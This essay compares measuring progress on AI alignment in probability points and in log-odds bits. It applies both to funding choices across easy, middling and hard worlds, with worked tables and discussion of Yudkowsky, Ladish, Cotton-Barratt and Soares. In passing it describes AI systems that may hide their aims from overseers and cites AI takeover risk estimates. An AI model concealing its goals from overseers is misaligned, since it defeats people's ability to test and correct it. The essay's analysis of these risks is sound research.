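As with the digits of the combination lock, the last project gains the most points only because it came last, while every project gets the same credit in bits. Projects also get equal credit in probability points, 5.05 each, if one averages each project's gain over all possible orders. Dropping any one project while the other nine go ahead would lower the probability by 16.7 points. These ten losses add up to 167 points, more than three times what the projects achieve together, because each figure assumes that all the other projects succeed.

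A funder deciding whether to pay for one of the projects needs to know whether the other nine will go ahead. If none of them will, hers adds 0.1 points. If each has an independent 50% chance, hers adds 3.0 points on average, and if all of them are certain, it adds 16.7. If she could instead spend the money on something certain to add one point, she should do so when none of the others will go ahead, and fund the project in the other two cases. Her project is worth 1 bit in all three cases, so measuring its value in bits doesn't help her decide.

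If she gives up because the first project adds only 0.1 probability points, even though the others are likely to follow, she has made a forecasting mistake. She can correct it and still measure progress in probability points.

### Geometric averages

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, has defended a general approach he calls geometric rationality, which would make Clara's preferences look less strange. The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product, and is never higher than the ordinary average. Maximising expected log odds is the same as maximising the geometric average of the odds. In the lottery between 0.1% and 1%, the odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 99, and their geometric average is about 1 to 314.

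Garrabrant thinks evolution inclined people towards geometric averages. Given enough time, Kelly bettors will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money, so natural selection may have favoured similar behaviour, which would help explain why people dislike risk. He says the question is best settled with data, which he hasn't studied closely. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* mentions a study of a more literal evolutionary model, in which Kelly betting appears to win only sometimes. A strategy that wins over many generations of bets also need not suit a single event that decides everything. Garrabrant admits that long-run success is hard to use as a justification if the world is about to end, but says people should be wary of dropping their most practised way of thinking in the last round.

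Garrabrant also values geometric averages for their fairness. If two people want the same indivisible prize, tossing a coin seems better than handing it to either of them. The axioms rule out this preference, because under them a lottery can't be better than its best possible result. In his account of betting, Garrabrant treats a person's conflicting hypotheses a little like people who each deserve some influence. Fairness is a good reason to give each person a chance at the prize, but it is much less clear why a hypothesis should have a claim to anything. If the survival probability is really 1%, the fact that a plan would have done badly at 0.1% makes nobody worse off.

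Garrabrant also argues that the case for utility functions assumes people should always act on what they have learned. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it pays you a large sum, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over a small sum on tails. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, but once the coin lands tails, paying only costs you money. An agent that sticks to the better plan must sometimes ignore what it has learned since making it, so Garrabrant concludes that rationality doesn't require a utility function.

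Even if he is right, this doesn't justify expected log odds. With only two final outcomes, anyone who judges whole plans by the chance of each outcome, and who prefers more chance of survival to less, will rank them by pooled survival probability, even without a utility function. Ranking the plans as Clara does requires treating uncertainty about which world she is in differently from chance within a world. Many people do this, and economists call their dislike of unknown chances ambiguity aversion. But Clara would dislike unknown chances when survival is unlikely and seek them out when it is likely, and fairness gives her no reason to switch at 50%.

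Garrabrant describes a case where geometric reasoning leads back to ordinary averages. Suppose someone wants to maximise the logarithm of the number of surviving civilisations, and there are a million like ours. One civilisation hardly changes the total, and a logarithm is almost a straight line over so small a change, so she should maximise her own civilisation's chance of survival. Garrabrant objects that similar civilisations may reason alike, in which case her decision affects them all. But if each survives or fails independently, the share that survives will be close to the survival probability, and she should still maximise that probability.

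He closed his series of essays by admitting that he had no complete theory and had mostly been suggesting that people multiply instead of add. His practical worry is about people who believe everything is doomed and take large risks on everyone's behalf because they think they have nothing to lose. He argues that their best hope is that their view of the world is wrong, and in that case they might ruin a good chance. He cites dignity points approvingly on this point.

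However, log odds don't reliably discourage such risks. A pessimist might have 90% credence that the chance of survival is 0.1% and 10% credence that it is 50%. Suppose a reckless plan would add one bit in the first case and remove one bit in the second. The plan gains 0.8 bits in expected log odds, so by that measure she should go ahead. Measured in probability points, she should reject it, because the expected gain from the first case is 0.09 points and the expected loss from the second is 1.67.

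## Dividing effort between easy, middling and hard worlds

Alignment work often helps only if the problem has a certain difficulty. Making sure that developers apply today's training methods carefully helps if those methods are good enough, while searching for a replacement for today's neural networks helps only if nobody can make those networks safe. A funder who doesn't know how hard alignment is has to choose between such projects, and her choice may depend on whether she measures progress in probability points or in bits.

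### One bit in one world

Suppose a funder, Dora, has 30% credence in an easy world where humanity's chance of survival is 95%, 40% in a middling world where it is 50%, and 30% in a hard world where it is 0.1%. Her pooled survival probability is 48.5%. She can fund one of three projects, each of which would add one bit in a different world and nothing in the other two.

| World helped | Survival there, before and after | Gain in pooled survival (points) | Gain in expected log odds (bits) | Gain in log odds of pooled survival (bits) |
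| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% to 97.4% | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| Middling | 50% to 66.7% | 6.7 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Hard | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.0017 |

Measured in probability points, the middling-world project is 9 times as good as the easy-world one and more than 220 times as good as the hard-world one. In expected log odds, the three projects are nearly equal, and the small difference comes entirely from Dora's credences.

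Dora could also count in bits by taking the log odds of her pooled probability, as in the last column. This ranks the projects in the same order as points do and values them in almost the same proportions. To make the hard-world project compare better with the others, she has to take the log odds in each world and then average them, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

To match one bit in the middling world, measured in points, the hard-world project would have to add about 8.2 bits. That means multiplying the odds there by almost 290 and raising survival from 0.1% to 22%. Smaller projects face a worse exchange rate:

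| Bits added in the middling world | Bits needed in the hard world for the same gain in pooled survival | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 173 |

The first few bits in a hard world add almost no probability, and only a large project reaches the steep part of the curve. A researcher who could add 0.003 bits in the middling world would have to add 0.76 bits, about 250 times as many, to do as much good in the hard one. As with the ten one-bit projects, work in the hard world is worth more if other people's work is certain to go ahead. If they add five bits, one further bit would add 0.88 points to Dora's pooled probability, 29 times as much as the first bit would.

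### Changing the credences and the projects

Dora's credences would have to change a lot to change the ranking in points. One bit adds 167 times as many points at 50% as at 0.1%, so the hard-world project adds more expected points only if she thinks the hard world is more than 167 times as likely as the middling one. If she gives the hard world 80% credence and the middling one 15%, the middling-world project still adds 31 times as many expected points.

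The survival probability within the hard world matters just as much, and it is harder to estimate. If it is 1% instead of 0.1%, the middling-world project is only 23 times as good as the hard-world project on Dora's original credences, and if it is 5%, 5 times as good. Few people could say confidently whether the survival probability in their hard world is 0.1% or 1%, but the difference changes the value of work there by a factor of ten.

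So little danger remains in the easy world that a project removing all of it would add only 1.5 points, which Dora could get from about a fifth of a bit in the middling world. But she may be overestimating the chance of survival in the easy world. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay about how humanity could fail at an easy problem, gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes extinction even then. If the chance of survival in the easy world is 90%, one bit there is worth 1.4 points, about twice as much as under Dora's estimate.

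Some projects would help however hard alignment turns out to be. One that added one bit in every world would raise pooled survival by 7.4 points, and 90% of that gain would come from the middling world. A broad project that adds half a bit in every world gains 0.5 bits in expected log odds, more than the 0.4 bits gained by a specialised project that adds one bit in the middling world alone. But the broad project raises pooled survival by only 3.9 points, compared with 6.7 for the specialised one. It would have to add about 0.89 bits in every world to match that 6.7-point gain.

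### Neglected problems and diminishing returns

So far each project has added a fixed number of bits, but an extra researcher usually achieves more where few people are already working. Suppose ten people work on the problems of each world, and doubling a group adds one bit in its world. Dora can hire 90 more people.

| Dora's aim | New people: easy | New people: middling | New people: hard | Pooled survival |
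| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest pooled survival | 9 | 81 | 0 | 65.3% |
| Highest expected log odds | 26 | 38 | 26 | 62.8% |

If Dora maximises expected log odds, she makes the size of each group proportional to her credence in its world and ignores how likely survival is there. This lowers the probability of survival by only 2.5 points, because the middling-world group is large under either plan and its last 40 members add much less than its first 40. But the 26 people she assigns to the hard world add only 0.08 points in total.

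Measured in probability points, Dora would have to hire about 400 people before it made sense to send one to the hard world. If one person already worked on the hard world, instead of ten, she would have to hire only about 108 first. Neglect therefore strengthens the case for the hard world, but only extreme neglect would make it the better choice from the start. At that stage, an extra hour of work would do equal good in both worlds only if the whole hard-world effort were one person spending 3% of her time on it.

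Work on hard worlds may also make slower progress. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin notes that progress gets harder further up his scale. In 2023 developers were already using the techniques from levels 2 and 3, while hopes of finding a safer replacement for deep learning, at level 9, seemed "pretty thin". If doubling the hard-world group adds only a third of a bit, the group has to be three times as neglected to compensate.

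The assumption that each doubling of effort brings the same benefit has some theoretical support. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on how to prioritise research, argued that it should hold roughly in any field with many separate problems, provided that their difficulties vary over several orders of magnitude and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable. In one of his simulations, researchers worked in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. After 1,000 units of effort, the rate of return was about a quarter of what it had been after 200, compared with the fifth that a constant benefit per doubling would predict.

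That argument applies only when there are many problems, each worth solving for its own sake. He recommended a different model for cases where one discovery matters far more than the rest, which may well be true of alignment.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt set out the single-problem model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He meant it for problems such as fusion power, where people don't know the difficulty even to the nearest order of magnitude. He assumed that total effort achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold D, when it solves the problem completely. This resembles Christiano's threshold model, except that the uncertainty is about the threshold.

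Someone this ignorant might spread her credence evenly over the logarithm of D, from a lowest plausible value x to a highest plausible value y. The chance that total effort z is enough is then

P(success) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and one more unit of effort adds

1 / (z ln(y/x))

This is the probability that the threshold is between z and z + 1. If it is below z, the problem is already solved, and if it is above z + 1, the extra unit isn't enough to solve it.

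Suppose D could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 units. Each doubling of effort then adds 10 points, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. In bits, a doubling is worth about 3.6 starting from a 1% chance of success, but only 0.6 starting from 45%. Expected log odds are undefined here because a fixed D determines the outcome in advance.

In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt estimated the value of one more unit of effort as kB/z. B is the benefit of a solution, z is the effort so far, and k measures how tractable the problem is:

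k = θ p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance that y units would be enough, and θ corrects for any evidence about whether success is plausible at the present level of effort.

Because of the logarithm, the upper limit on how much effort the problem might take matters surprisingly little. Raising the limit from 100 times the effort so far to a million times raises ln(y/z) from 4.6 to 13.8, so the work is still a third as valuable. The other two factors, p and θ, can make the work almost worthless. A perpetual motion machine has a p close to zero, and sending people to other stars has a θ close to zero, because everyone knows it can't happen soon.

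Two pessimists can therefore agree that alignment is probably very hard but have reason to expect different gains from more work. One thinks the problem is soluble but might take anywhere from slightly more work to a million times more. She should expect 5 points from each doubling of effort and should keep working. The other is sure that it will take at least a thousand times more work than anyone will do, so she should expect almost nothing from a doubling.

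A reader asked how the model deals with problems that might be impossible, such as casting a levitation spell. Cotton-Barratt answered that one should multiply the value of the work by the probability that the problem can be solved.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) uses the same kind of model to argue that claims of enormous differences in tractability need special support. One problem can be 100 times less tractable than another if returns are far from logarithmic or if nobody has a feasible plan of attack. Dora's hard world is outside the usual range because a bit there adds 167 times fewer points than in the middling world. By choosing 0.1%, she is therefore making a strong claim that the threshold is very unlikely to lie just ahead, and she needs a reason for it beyond not knowing how hard the problem is.

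Such reasons do exist for some problems. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but it was already clear that doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't get one to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a real difference.

Alignment also differs from fusion in having a deadline. Cotton-Barratt mostly valued research for bringing a solution forward, because people will probably solve a soluble problem eventually. But a solution to alignment is no use if very capable AI arrives first. Dora should therefore consider the total effort that will have gone into alignment by the time such AI arrives, and ask how likely it is that the threshold lies just beyond that total. Work that seems far too early to matter today can still make the difference in reaching the threshold.

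### Where researchers place alignment

Dora's credences are invented, but they resemble some that people in the field have given. In 2023 Chris Olah drew a diagram with alignment difficulty on the horizontal axis, marked "trivial", "steam engine", "Apollo", "P vs. NP" and "impossible". Curves showed how different groups spread their beliefs over the scale. The curve for Anthropic, where Olah works, has its main peak between "steam engine" and "Apollo" and a smaller one around "impossible".

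According to Martin, Olah concluded from this uncertainty that people should extend safety research towards harder cases by working on any method that reduces the risk in some scenario and that nobody would otherwise develop. This rule accounts for neglect, but a funder can't use it to decide how much progress in a middling world to give up for progress in a hard one.

In its 2023 strategy statement, Anthropic described a portfolio of research aimed mainly at intermediate scenarios, where it expected safety research to have the most impact. It thought such research was unlikely to reduce the risk much in pessimistic scenarios. In those, it planned instead to gather evidence that alignment techniques don't work and to persuade governments and others to stop the development of dangerous systems. It warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful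 systems exist.

An Anthropic employee who answered questions about the statement online said that the company had no official probabilities, but that its staff, on average, gave nearly equal weight to every level of difficulty. The employee called even a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario terrifying. Even so, much of the company's research was aimed at relatively optimistic worlds, because work there might raise the chance of success from, say, 20% to 30%, a gain of 10 points or 0.78 bits. The employee was clearly measuring progress in points, since a gain of 0.78 bits is also what it takes to move a hard world from 0.1% to 0.17%.

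Gathering evidence for a ban could still be worthwhile when measured in points. Suppose a campaign in Dora's hard world has a 10% chance of producing a ban that raises the chance of survival there to 50%, and otherwise changes nothing. It would add 1.5 points to her pooled probability, twice as much as one bit in the easy world and 50 times as much as a certain bit in the hard one. If she instead averages the log odds of the campaign's two possible results, she values it at 10% of 9.96 bits, about the same as the certain bit. People who count in points and care about hard worlds should therefore look for long shots that could greatly raise the chance of survival.

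*How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up to Martin's scale, gives another reason modest technical projects may achieve little in the hardest worlds. At levels 1 to 3, developers can fix mistakes much as they debug ordinary software. At levels 4 to 7, a system may hide its aims, and overseers need better ways to test it or look inside it. At levels 8 to 10, methods that work on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones, and developers may get only one attempt. In such a world, research that seems to make steady progress might add no bits.

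Hubinger's view in 2025 was still close to the Anthropic curve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argued that the failures seen so far were the easy kind, because people could detect them by reading what the systems wrote. He didn't expect developers to fail if they faced only problems like these. He was more worried about training systems to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a company. In early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this at 20–25%, and nearly two years later he thought developers had barely begun to encounter it. He wanted researchers to work on such problems now instead of leaving them all to future AI systems, partly because they would need to know what to ask for and whether to trust the answers. On Dora's scale, he mostly recommended work for middling worlds, since he thought a problem as large as Apollo was still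 quite possible.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) attempts to put numbers on Olah's scale by estimating how much work each of its landmarks took.

| Problem | Estimated person-years of work |
| --- | --- |
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo, including earlier rocketry | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, work so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| P versus NP, total needed | 6,000–60,000 |
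| AI safety and alignment, work so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The essay then compares progress at equal amounts of work. After 3,600 person-years, steam engineers had a good safety valve and most of the relevant physics, and after 27,000 they had nearly finished. Rocket engineers had V-2s after 3,600 and a test missile with a 200-mile range after 27,000. The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at a comparable stage but more advanced than rocketry, and guesses that it is 10–20% done. So if alignment doesn't require a deep new idea, it should take more work than steam safety and less than Apollo.

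The figures are very rough. Most came from chatbots, whose estimates of the work done on alignment differed several-fold, and the figure of 10–20% is the author's judgement. Person-years are also a poor measure of difficulty at the far end of the scale, where solving P versus NP might take no more work than developing the steam engine but needs ideas that few people can look for. Someone who places alignment at that end may think most of the work so far was useless for the real problem.

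Still, the estimates can be used in Cotton-Barratt's model. If 10,000 person-years is 10–20% of what alignment needs, the threshold is only about two to three doublings away. Someone less sure could spread her credence evenly over the doublings between 10,000 person-years and Apollo's 3.5 million, and each doubling of total effort would then add about 12 points. The author expected powerful AI within perhaps 5 to 20 years, doubted that the field would finish in time, and proposed more than doubling its growth rate.

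Other researchers have moved further towards the easy end. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. At the midpoints of these ranges, one bit would have added 16 points before the change and 3 after it. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Optimism, like pessimism, reduces the value of alignment work in points but not in bits.

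People can also divide the possible worlds by how seriously society takes the problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five scenarios and estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the one where society takes the problem most seriously and 75% in the one where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He recommended concentrating on the third and fourth scenarios. If avoiding a takeover counts as survival, a bit is worth between about 3 and 17 points anywhere in his range. Comparisons made in points and in bits can therefore differ by a factor of about five, compared with well over a hundred for Dora, because none of his scenarios is nearly as hopeless as her hard world.

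### If the pessimist is mistaken

One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 post noticed that the choice of measure affects how pessimists should treat the possibility that they are wrong. A pessimist who counts in probability points has a reason to favour actions that would work if she were too pessimistic, because humanity would then be closer to the middle of the success curve, where the same progress adds much more probability. This reason disappears if she counts in bits, because the same progress then has equal value everywhere on the curve.

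Suppose Erin is 95% sure that she lives in Dora's hard world, and gives the other 5% to the middling one. Her pooled survival probability is 2.6%, and 96% of that comes from the middling world. One bit of progress in the middling world would add 0.83 percentage points to the pooled probability, and one bit in the hard world would add 0.09. She should therefore prefer the middling-world project, although by expected log odds the hard-world project is 19 times as good, because she thinks the hard world is 19 times as likely.

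One bit raises the chance of survival by a third in a middling world, from 50% to 67%, and nearly doubles it in a hard world where it starts at 0.1%. The middling-world project is therefore better in points whenever the middling world contributes more than three times as much as the hard one to the pooled probability of survival. The same test works for someone whose pooled probability is 0.1%. If more than three-quarters of that 0.1% comes from middling worlds, she should aim her work at those worlds.

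Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for good surprises fits this reasoning. Measured in probability points, preparing for a good surprise is worth more than its probability alone would suggest. Someone who averages log odds across possible worlds has no such reason to favour this preparation over work aimed at the world she expects.

This differs from assuming that the convenient world is the real one, which would hide any harm a project does in other worlds. Martin warns that work on a technique that turns out to be inadequate can make AI more capable while hiding its misalignment. Suppose a project would add one bit in Erin's middling world and remove one bit in her hard world. It would raise pooled survival by 0.79 points but lower expected log odds by 0.9 bits. Two people who agree with Erin about every fact could therefore disagree about whether the project is worth funding or reckless. Martin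 thinks uncertainty about difficulty also helps explain a common complaint among alignment researchers, that everyone more optimistic than they are is just making AI more capable.

A critic of Anthropic's strategy raised a similar worry about building the most advanced systems to study them. The critic argued that doing so might be fine if alignment is easy but very dangerous if it is nearly impossible, and that a company that takes every scenario seriously can always justify going ahead by pointing to an optimistic one. Another commenter added that the developers most willing to take such risks will tend to be those who happen to overestimate the chance of a middling world.

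Counting in points doesn't justify this, because the risks may not be limited to the hard world. If building advanced systems sooner leaves less time for research, it could lower the chance of survival in the middling world too. A drop of a tenth of a bit there would lose Erin 0.087 points, nearly as much as she would gain from a whole bit in the hard world.

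## Assuming the world is one where the work can succeed

A pessimist who measures progress in probability points aims most of her work at worlds where it can still make a difference. She may also be tempted to act as if she were certain to live in one of them, because ignoring the hard worlds seems harmless if they are lost whatever she does. In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued at length against people who reason this way about their own plans for saving the world.

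### The argument step by step

Call a world winnable if the work can succeed there. The argument then runs:

1. An action is worth whatever it adds to the probability of survival.
2. In a hopeless world, no action adds anything.
3. Hopeless worlds therefore make no difference to which action is best.
4. So people should act as if their world is winnable.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Suppose Felix, a funder, has 90% credence in a hopeless world and 10% in a winnable one with a 20% chance of survival. One plan would raise that 20% to 30%, and another to 25%. They add 1 point and 0.5 points to his pooled survival probability. If he assumes the world is winnable, they seem to add 10 and 5. He still ranks the plans correctly, but both figures are ten times too large.

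The size of the figures matters when the plans cost money. If Felix values a probability point at $10 billion and the better plan costs $30 billion, he should turn it down, but under his assumption it looks like a bargain. He would also see no reason to pay for a test of whether the world is winnable, because he has already assumed that it is.

Step 2 is rarely true of the worlds people call hopeless. If the chance of survival in Felix's bad world is 3%, and the better plan would cut it to 1%, the plan loses 1.8 points there and gains only 1 in the winnable world.

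The argument only tempts people who count in points, since expected log odds give a bit in a hard world its full weight.

### Several assumptions at once

Yudkowsky complained that when people meet an unpleasant fact that would doom them, they decide they may as well assume it away, and then do the same with the next one. If each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 9% for two assumptions, 2.7% for three, and 0.24% for five. He wrote that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it exactly once, and he thought people who reason this way usually don't keep count.

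Suppose one plan needs all five assumptions and would add 50 points if they held, while a second needs only one of them and would add 2 points if it held. The first plan adds 0.12 points to the pooled probability and the second adds 0.6. Someone who assumes all five hold will think the first plan is 25 times as good as the second, when it is about a fifth as good, because she ignores how the second plan helps in worlds where the other four assumptions fail.

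Convenient assumptions may not be independent, since several may be true together if alignment turns out to be easier than expected. If the first of five has a 30% chance and each later one has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, all five leave 12% of the probability, about 50 times the 0.24% left by five independent assumptions at 30% each. The limit of one assumption is also only a rule of thumb, since a single assumption with a 0.2% chance leaves even less. The remaining probability is what matters, and someone who keeps track of it is already weighting worlds by her credence in them.

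Some assumptions are hard to avoid, and Ladish, who otherwise shared Yudkowsky's worry, made an exception for things that must work for anyone to survive. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one even if the others will probably not come together in time. If survival requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, raising one to 60% adds 0.24 percentage points to the chance of survival. Assuming the other four succeed would make the gain look like 30 points, but it would not exclude any world in which people survive, since survival requires those four.

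### What surviving worlds look like

Yudkowsky's most basic objection was that most worlds that survive don't do so through somebody's clever scheme. He expected survival to depend on a pleasant surprise, so he thought the survivors would be people who had faced their situation as it looked and therefore had the resources and sanity to make use of a surprise. The particular surprise that a scheme needs is much less likely than a pleasant surprise of any kind.

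Suppose there are ten possible lucky breaks, each with a 0.5% chance, and at most one will happen. A specialised plan would add 40 points if its own break happened and nothing otherwise. General preparation would add 10 points whichever break happened. The specialised plan is worth 0.2 points in expectation, and general preparation is worth 0.5. The specialised plan would be better only if its break were more than three times as likely as each of the others.

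This reasoning also starts from the worlds that survive, but unlike Felix's, it leaves open how they survive. Its weak point is that we can only guess how many kinds of luck general preparation would help with, because nobody has a sample of surviving worlds to study.

Yudkowsky also thought people greatly overestimate the chance that their assumptions are true. He expected alignment to be at least as unforgiving as rocket prototyping or computer security. In such a field, he wrote, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice, and one that seems certain to work, even to him, has perhaps a 50% chance. If the five assumptions given a 30% chance each really have a 10% chance each, the chance that all five hold is 0.001%. He offered no data for the size of this discount, and taken literally it would rule out most research ideas at an early stage. Some discount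 seems right, because people choose the schemes that look best to them, and those tend to be the ones whose chances they have most overestimated.

Finally, he thought desperate schemes usually do harm. Their inventors often dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and the schemes draw money and effort away from work that would help in the world as it appears to be.

These objections are all claims about how likely various worlds are and what a plan would do in them. They count against assuming the convenient world, but Felix can include them all when he weights each world by his credence in it and by what the work would change there. Yudkowsky seems to have agreed, since he described his objections as what expected utility recommends after common-sense adjustments.

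### Playing to your outs

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, the "outs" of a player who is losing badly are the cards that would still let her win. Suppose she will lose next turn unless she draws one of two cards from the 40 left in her deck. She has a 5% chance of drawing one, and should make whatever play lets her win if she does, even if it means a heavier defeat if she draws any of the other 38.

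Ladish objected to the name "dying with dignity", though not to log odds as the goal, and proposed "playing to your outs" instead. He called the strategy identical to Yudkowsky's but wanted people to picture a careful player still trying to win. He told readers not to bet on one unlikely scheme and said they might instead spend most of their time looking for outs, such as new alignment strategies, extremely talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race between developers.

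The card player is maximising her probability of winning, so the comparison fits probability points better than the goal Ladish had accepted. She can ignore the 38 bad draws because she loses whatever she does if one comes up. One commenter suggested that playing to one's outs may satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a way that the log-odds approach doesn't.

Joe Collman, another commenter on Ladish's post, objected that people working on alignment, unlike card players, don't know their outs. What looks like an out may not be one, and the outs they can think of may be a small share of those that exist. By playing to the outs they know, they may ruin others they haven't noticed. Collman gave the example of buying time. Many bad plans for buying time would look rational to someone who assumed there was no other way to survive, and people can assume this without noticing if they don't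 ask whether someone else might find an approach they missed.

Another comment noted that one possible out is that the next few turns go better than the player expects. If so, she should usually play well in the ordinary way. For a pessimist about alignment, the equivalent out is being wrong about how hard the problem is.

Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find. He said he knew of none and was working on things that an out might require. In practice this is close to what one defender of "dignity" recommended, which was to act like programmers who tidy up their code when they can't find a bug.

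Another commenter imagined 100 people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do a lot of random things "often at cross-purposes". Suppose survival has a 15% chance, exactly one of 100 possible outs is real, and each person works on a different one. The right plan adds 10 points, but each of the other 99 interferes and subtracts 0.2. Together they lower the chance of survival to 5.2%, although each person believes she is adding 10 points because she assumes her own out is real. If she gave her out its proper 1% credence, she would expect to lower the chance by about 0.1 points and would stop. If the wrong plans did no harm, spreading out would be a good idea, because somebody would be working on the real out.

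Collman also thought that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to come up with than one that solves the problem, so even a few readers who took the slogan as permission for drastic action could outweigh many who took it well. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, though this offers little reassurance because the attack killed more than a dozen people. Ladish was more worried about a shortage of good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan will fail.

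The slogan also omits the sacrifice an out may require. In a game, the worst win is better than the best loss, but in life, as one reader noted, a drastic action that raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points might be worth a lot of pain, while the same action might not be worth it for 0.02 points, even if it is the best out available. Measured in points, the larger gain is 100 times the smaller one. Starting from a survival probability of 0.1%, it is only 17 times as large in bits (4.4 against 0.26), so a pessimist who uses bits to decide how much pain to accept may accept far too much for the smaller gain.

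### An out that takes forty years

People still use the idea of outs to choose projects. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, TsviBT (2026) argues for developing ways to choose or edit the genes of future children, in the hope that some of them will grow up intelligent enough to solve alignment or find another way of avoiding extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI likely to take over the world soon after someone builds it, may arrive while they are still at school. TsviBT accepts that the project is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but also argues that there are few outs if it comes in five, so those worlds deserve less weight than their probability alone would suggest.

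This could easily turn into assuming that AGI is far away, a mistake the essay avoids by assigning a probability to each possible arrival date. Suppose the project would bring a rescue after 40 years instead of 50, and humanity survives if the rescue comes before AGI. The project then affects whether humanity survives only if AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50. TsviBT calculates the gain for yearly chances of AGI of 5% and 10%. The table adds a rate of 20%, at which AGI has an even chance of arriving in about three years, and also gives each gain in bits. The last column shows the mistake of assuming that AGI is far away.

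| Chance of AGI each year | Gain in survival probability (points) | Gain in log odds (bits) | Apparent gain if one assumes no AGI for 40 years (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.2 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 65 |
| 20% | 0.012 | 3.2 | 89 |

The sooner someone expects AGI, the fewer probability points the project adds. Assuming 40 safe years reverses this, so the project looks best to the people it is least likely to help. The gain in bits also rises the sooner someone expects AGI, because the survival probability starts so low that the project multiplies it many times. For someone who accepts the 20% rate, the 3.2 bits aren't evidence that the project suits her views especially well, because anything else that added 0.012 points from the same starting point would also add 3.2 bits.

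### The exchange about 2^−75

A discussion in 2024 raised the question of whether survival could be so unlikely that working on it is pointless. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposed a trade between branches of the universe. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches in which quantum events turn out differently. People in branches where alignment succeeds could devote some of their resources to the goals of unaligned AIs in other branches, if those AIs spare the humans there.

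Nate Soares of MIRI replied that if Earth is doomed, the branches where nearly the same people survive are probably too rare for the survivors to trade on behalf of the doomed people. He said that if the share of such branches is 2^−75, or about one in 38 sextillion, survivors could offer their entire universe and still not buy the doomed people one star. He guessed that the true share was far smaller, but said he had not chosen the 75 by trying to estimate it. The figure is therefore a threshold for a trade in worlds where Earth is already doomed, not his estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival.

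Matolcsi asked why Soares worked on AI safety if the outcome was so settled, when he could earn money and donate it for malaria bednets. Soares answered that physics has probably settled the outcome, but nobody knows which way. He asked whether someone in a fully deterministic universe, unsure whether they would live or die, should give up just because the answer was already fixed. Someone who thinks civilisation is as likely to get through clumsily as alignment is to be far beyond anyone's abilities still puts the chance of survival at about 50%.

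Matolcsi didn't think this was enough. Quantum accidents determine who is born, who falls ill and who loses a month of work. If Soares's work made much difference to survival, branches where he was luckier would survive noticeably more often, and the overall share of surviving branches couldn't be as low as 2^−75. Given that share, Matolcsi calculated that a year of Soares's work could add at most 2^−62 to the probability of survival. He thought the astronomical stakes might still justify the work, but that if the share were 2^−100, Soares should work on malaria instead.

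Greenblatt made a similar argument, supposing that an AI takeover would be one part in ten billion more likely if Soares had never existed. A single random event before his birth could have decided whether he, or someone equally useful, was born, so one such event can change the risk by far more than 2^−75. Even one extra week of his work, gained by avoiding an illness, would then lower the risk by about one part in ten trillion.

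These limits on what work can achieve have a gap. A commenter called mattmacdermott noted that many people's work might matter even if one person's doesn't, as with voting. Random accidents often make one researcher lose a week, but they hardly ever change a million minds at once, so we can infer little from a limit based on such accidents about what a large group could do by deciding together.

Soares eventually mostly agreed about where his work could matter. He had meant the extreme figure to apply to people who can already hear an AI's factories approaching. His best guess was that a doomed Earth in 2024 was also more than 75 quantum coin flips from safety, but he hadn't thought about it in detail. He said he was motivated instead by worlds where Earth only looks unsalvageable.

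That answer depends on counting in probability points. Suppose Grace is 99% confident that she is in a world where the chance of survival is 2^−75, and gives 1% to a world that looks just as bad but where the chance is 10%. Her pooled survival probability is 0.1%, nearly all of it from the second world. One bit of progress in the second world would add 0.08 points, about 30 billion billion times as much as one bit in the first. Expected log odds would favour the project for the first world by 99 to 1, just as they favoured Erin's hard-world project by 19 to 1.

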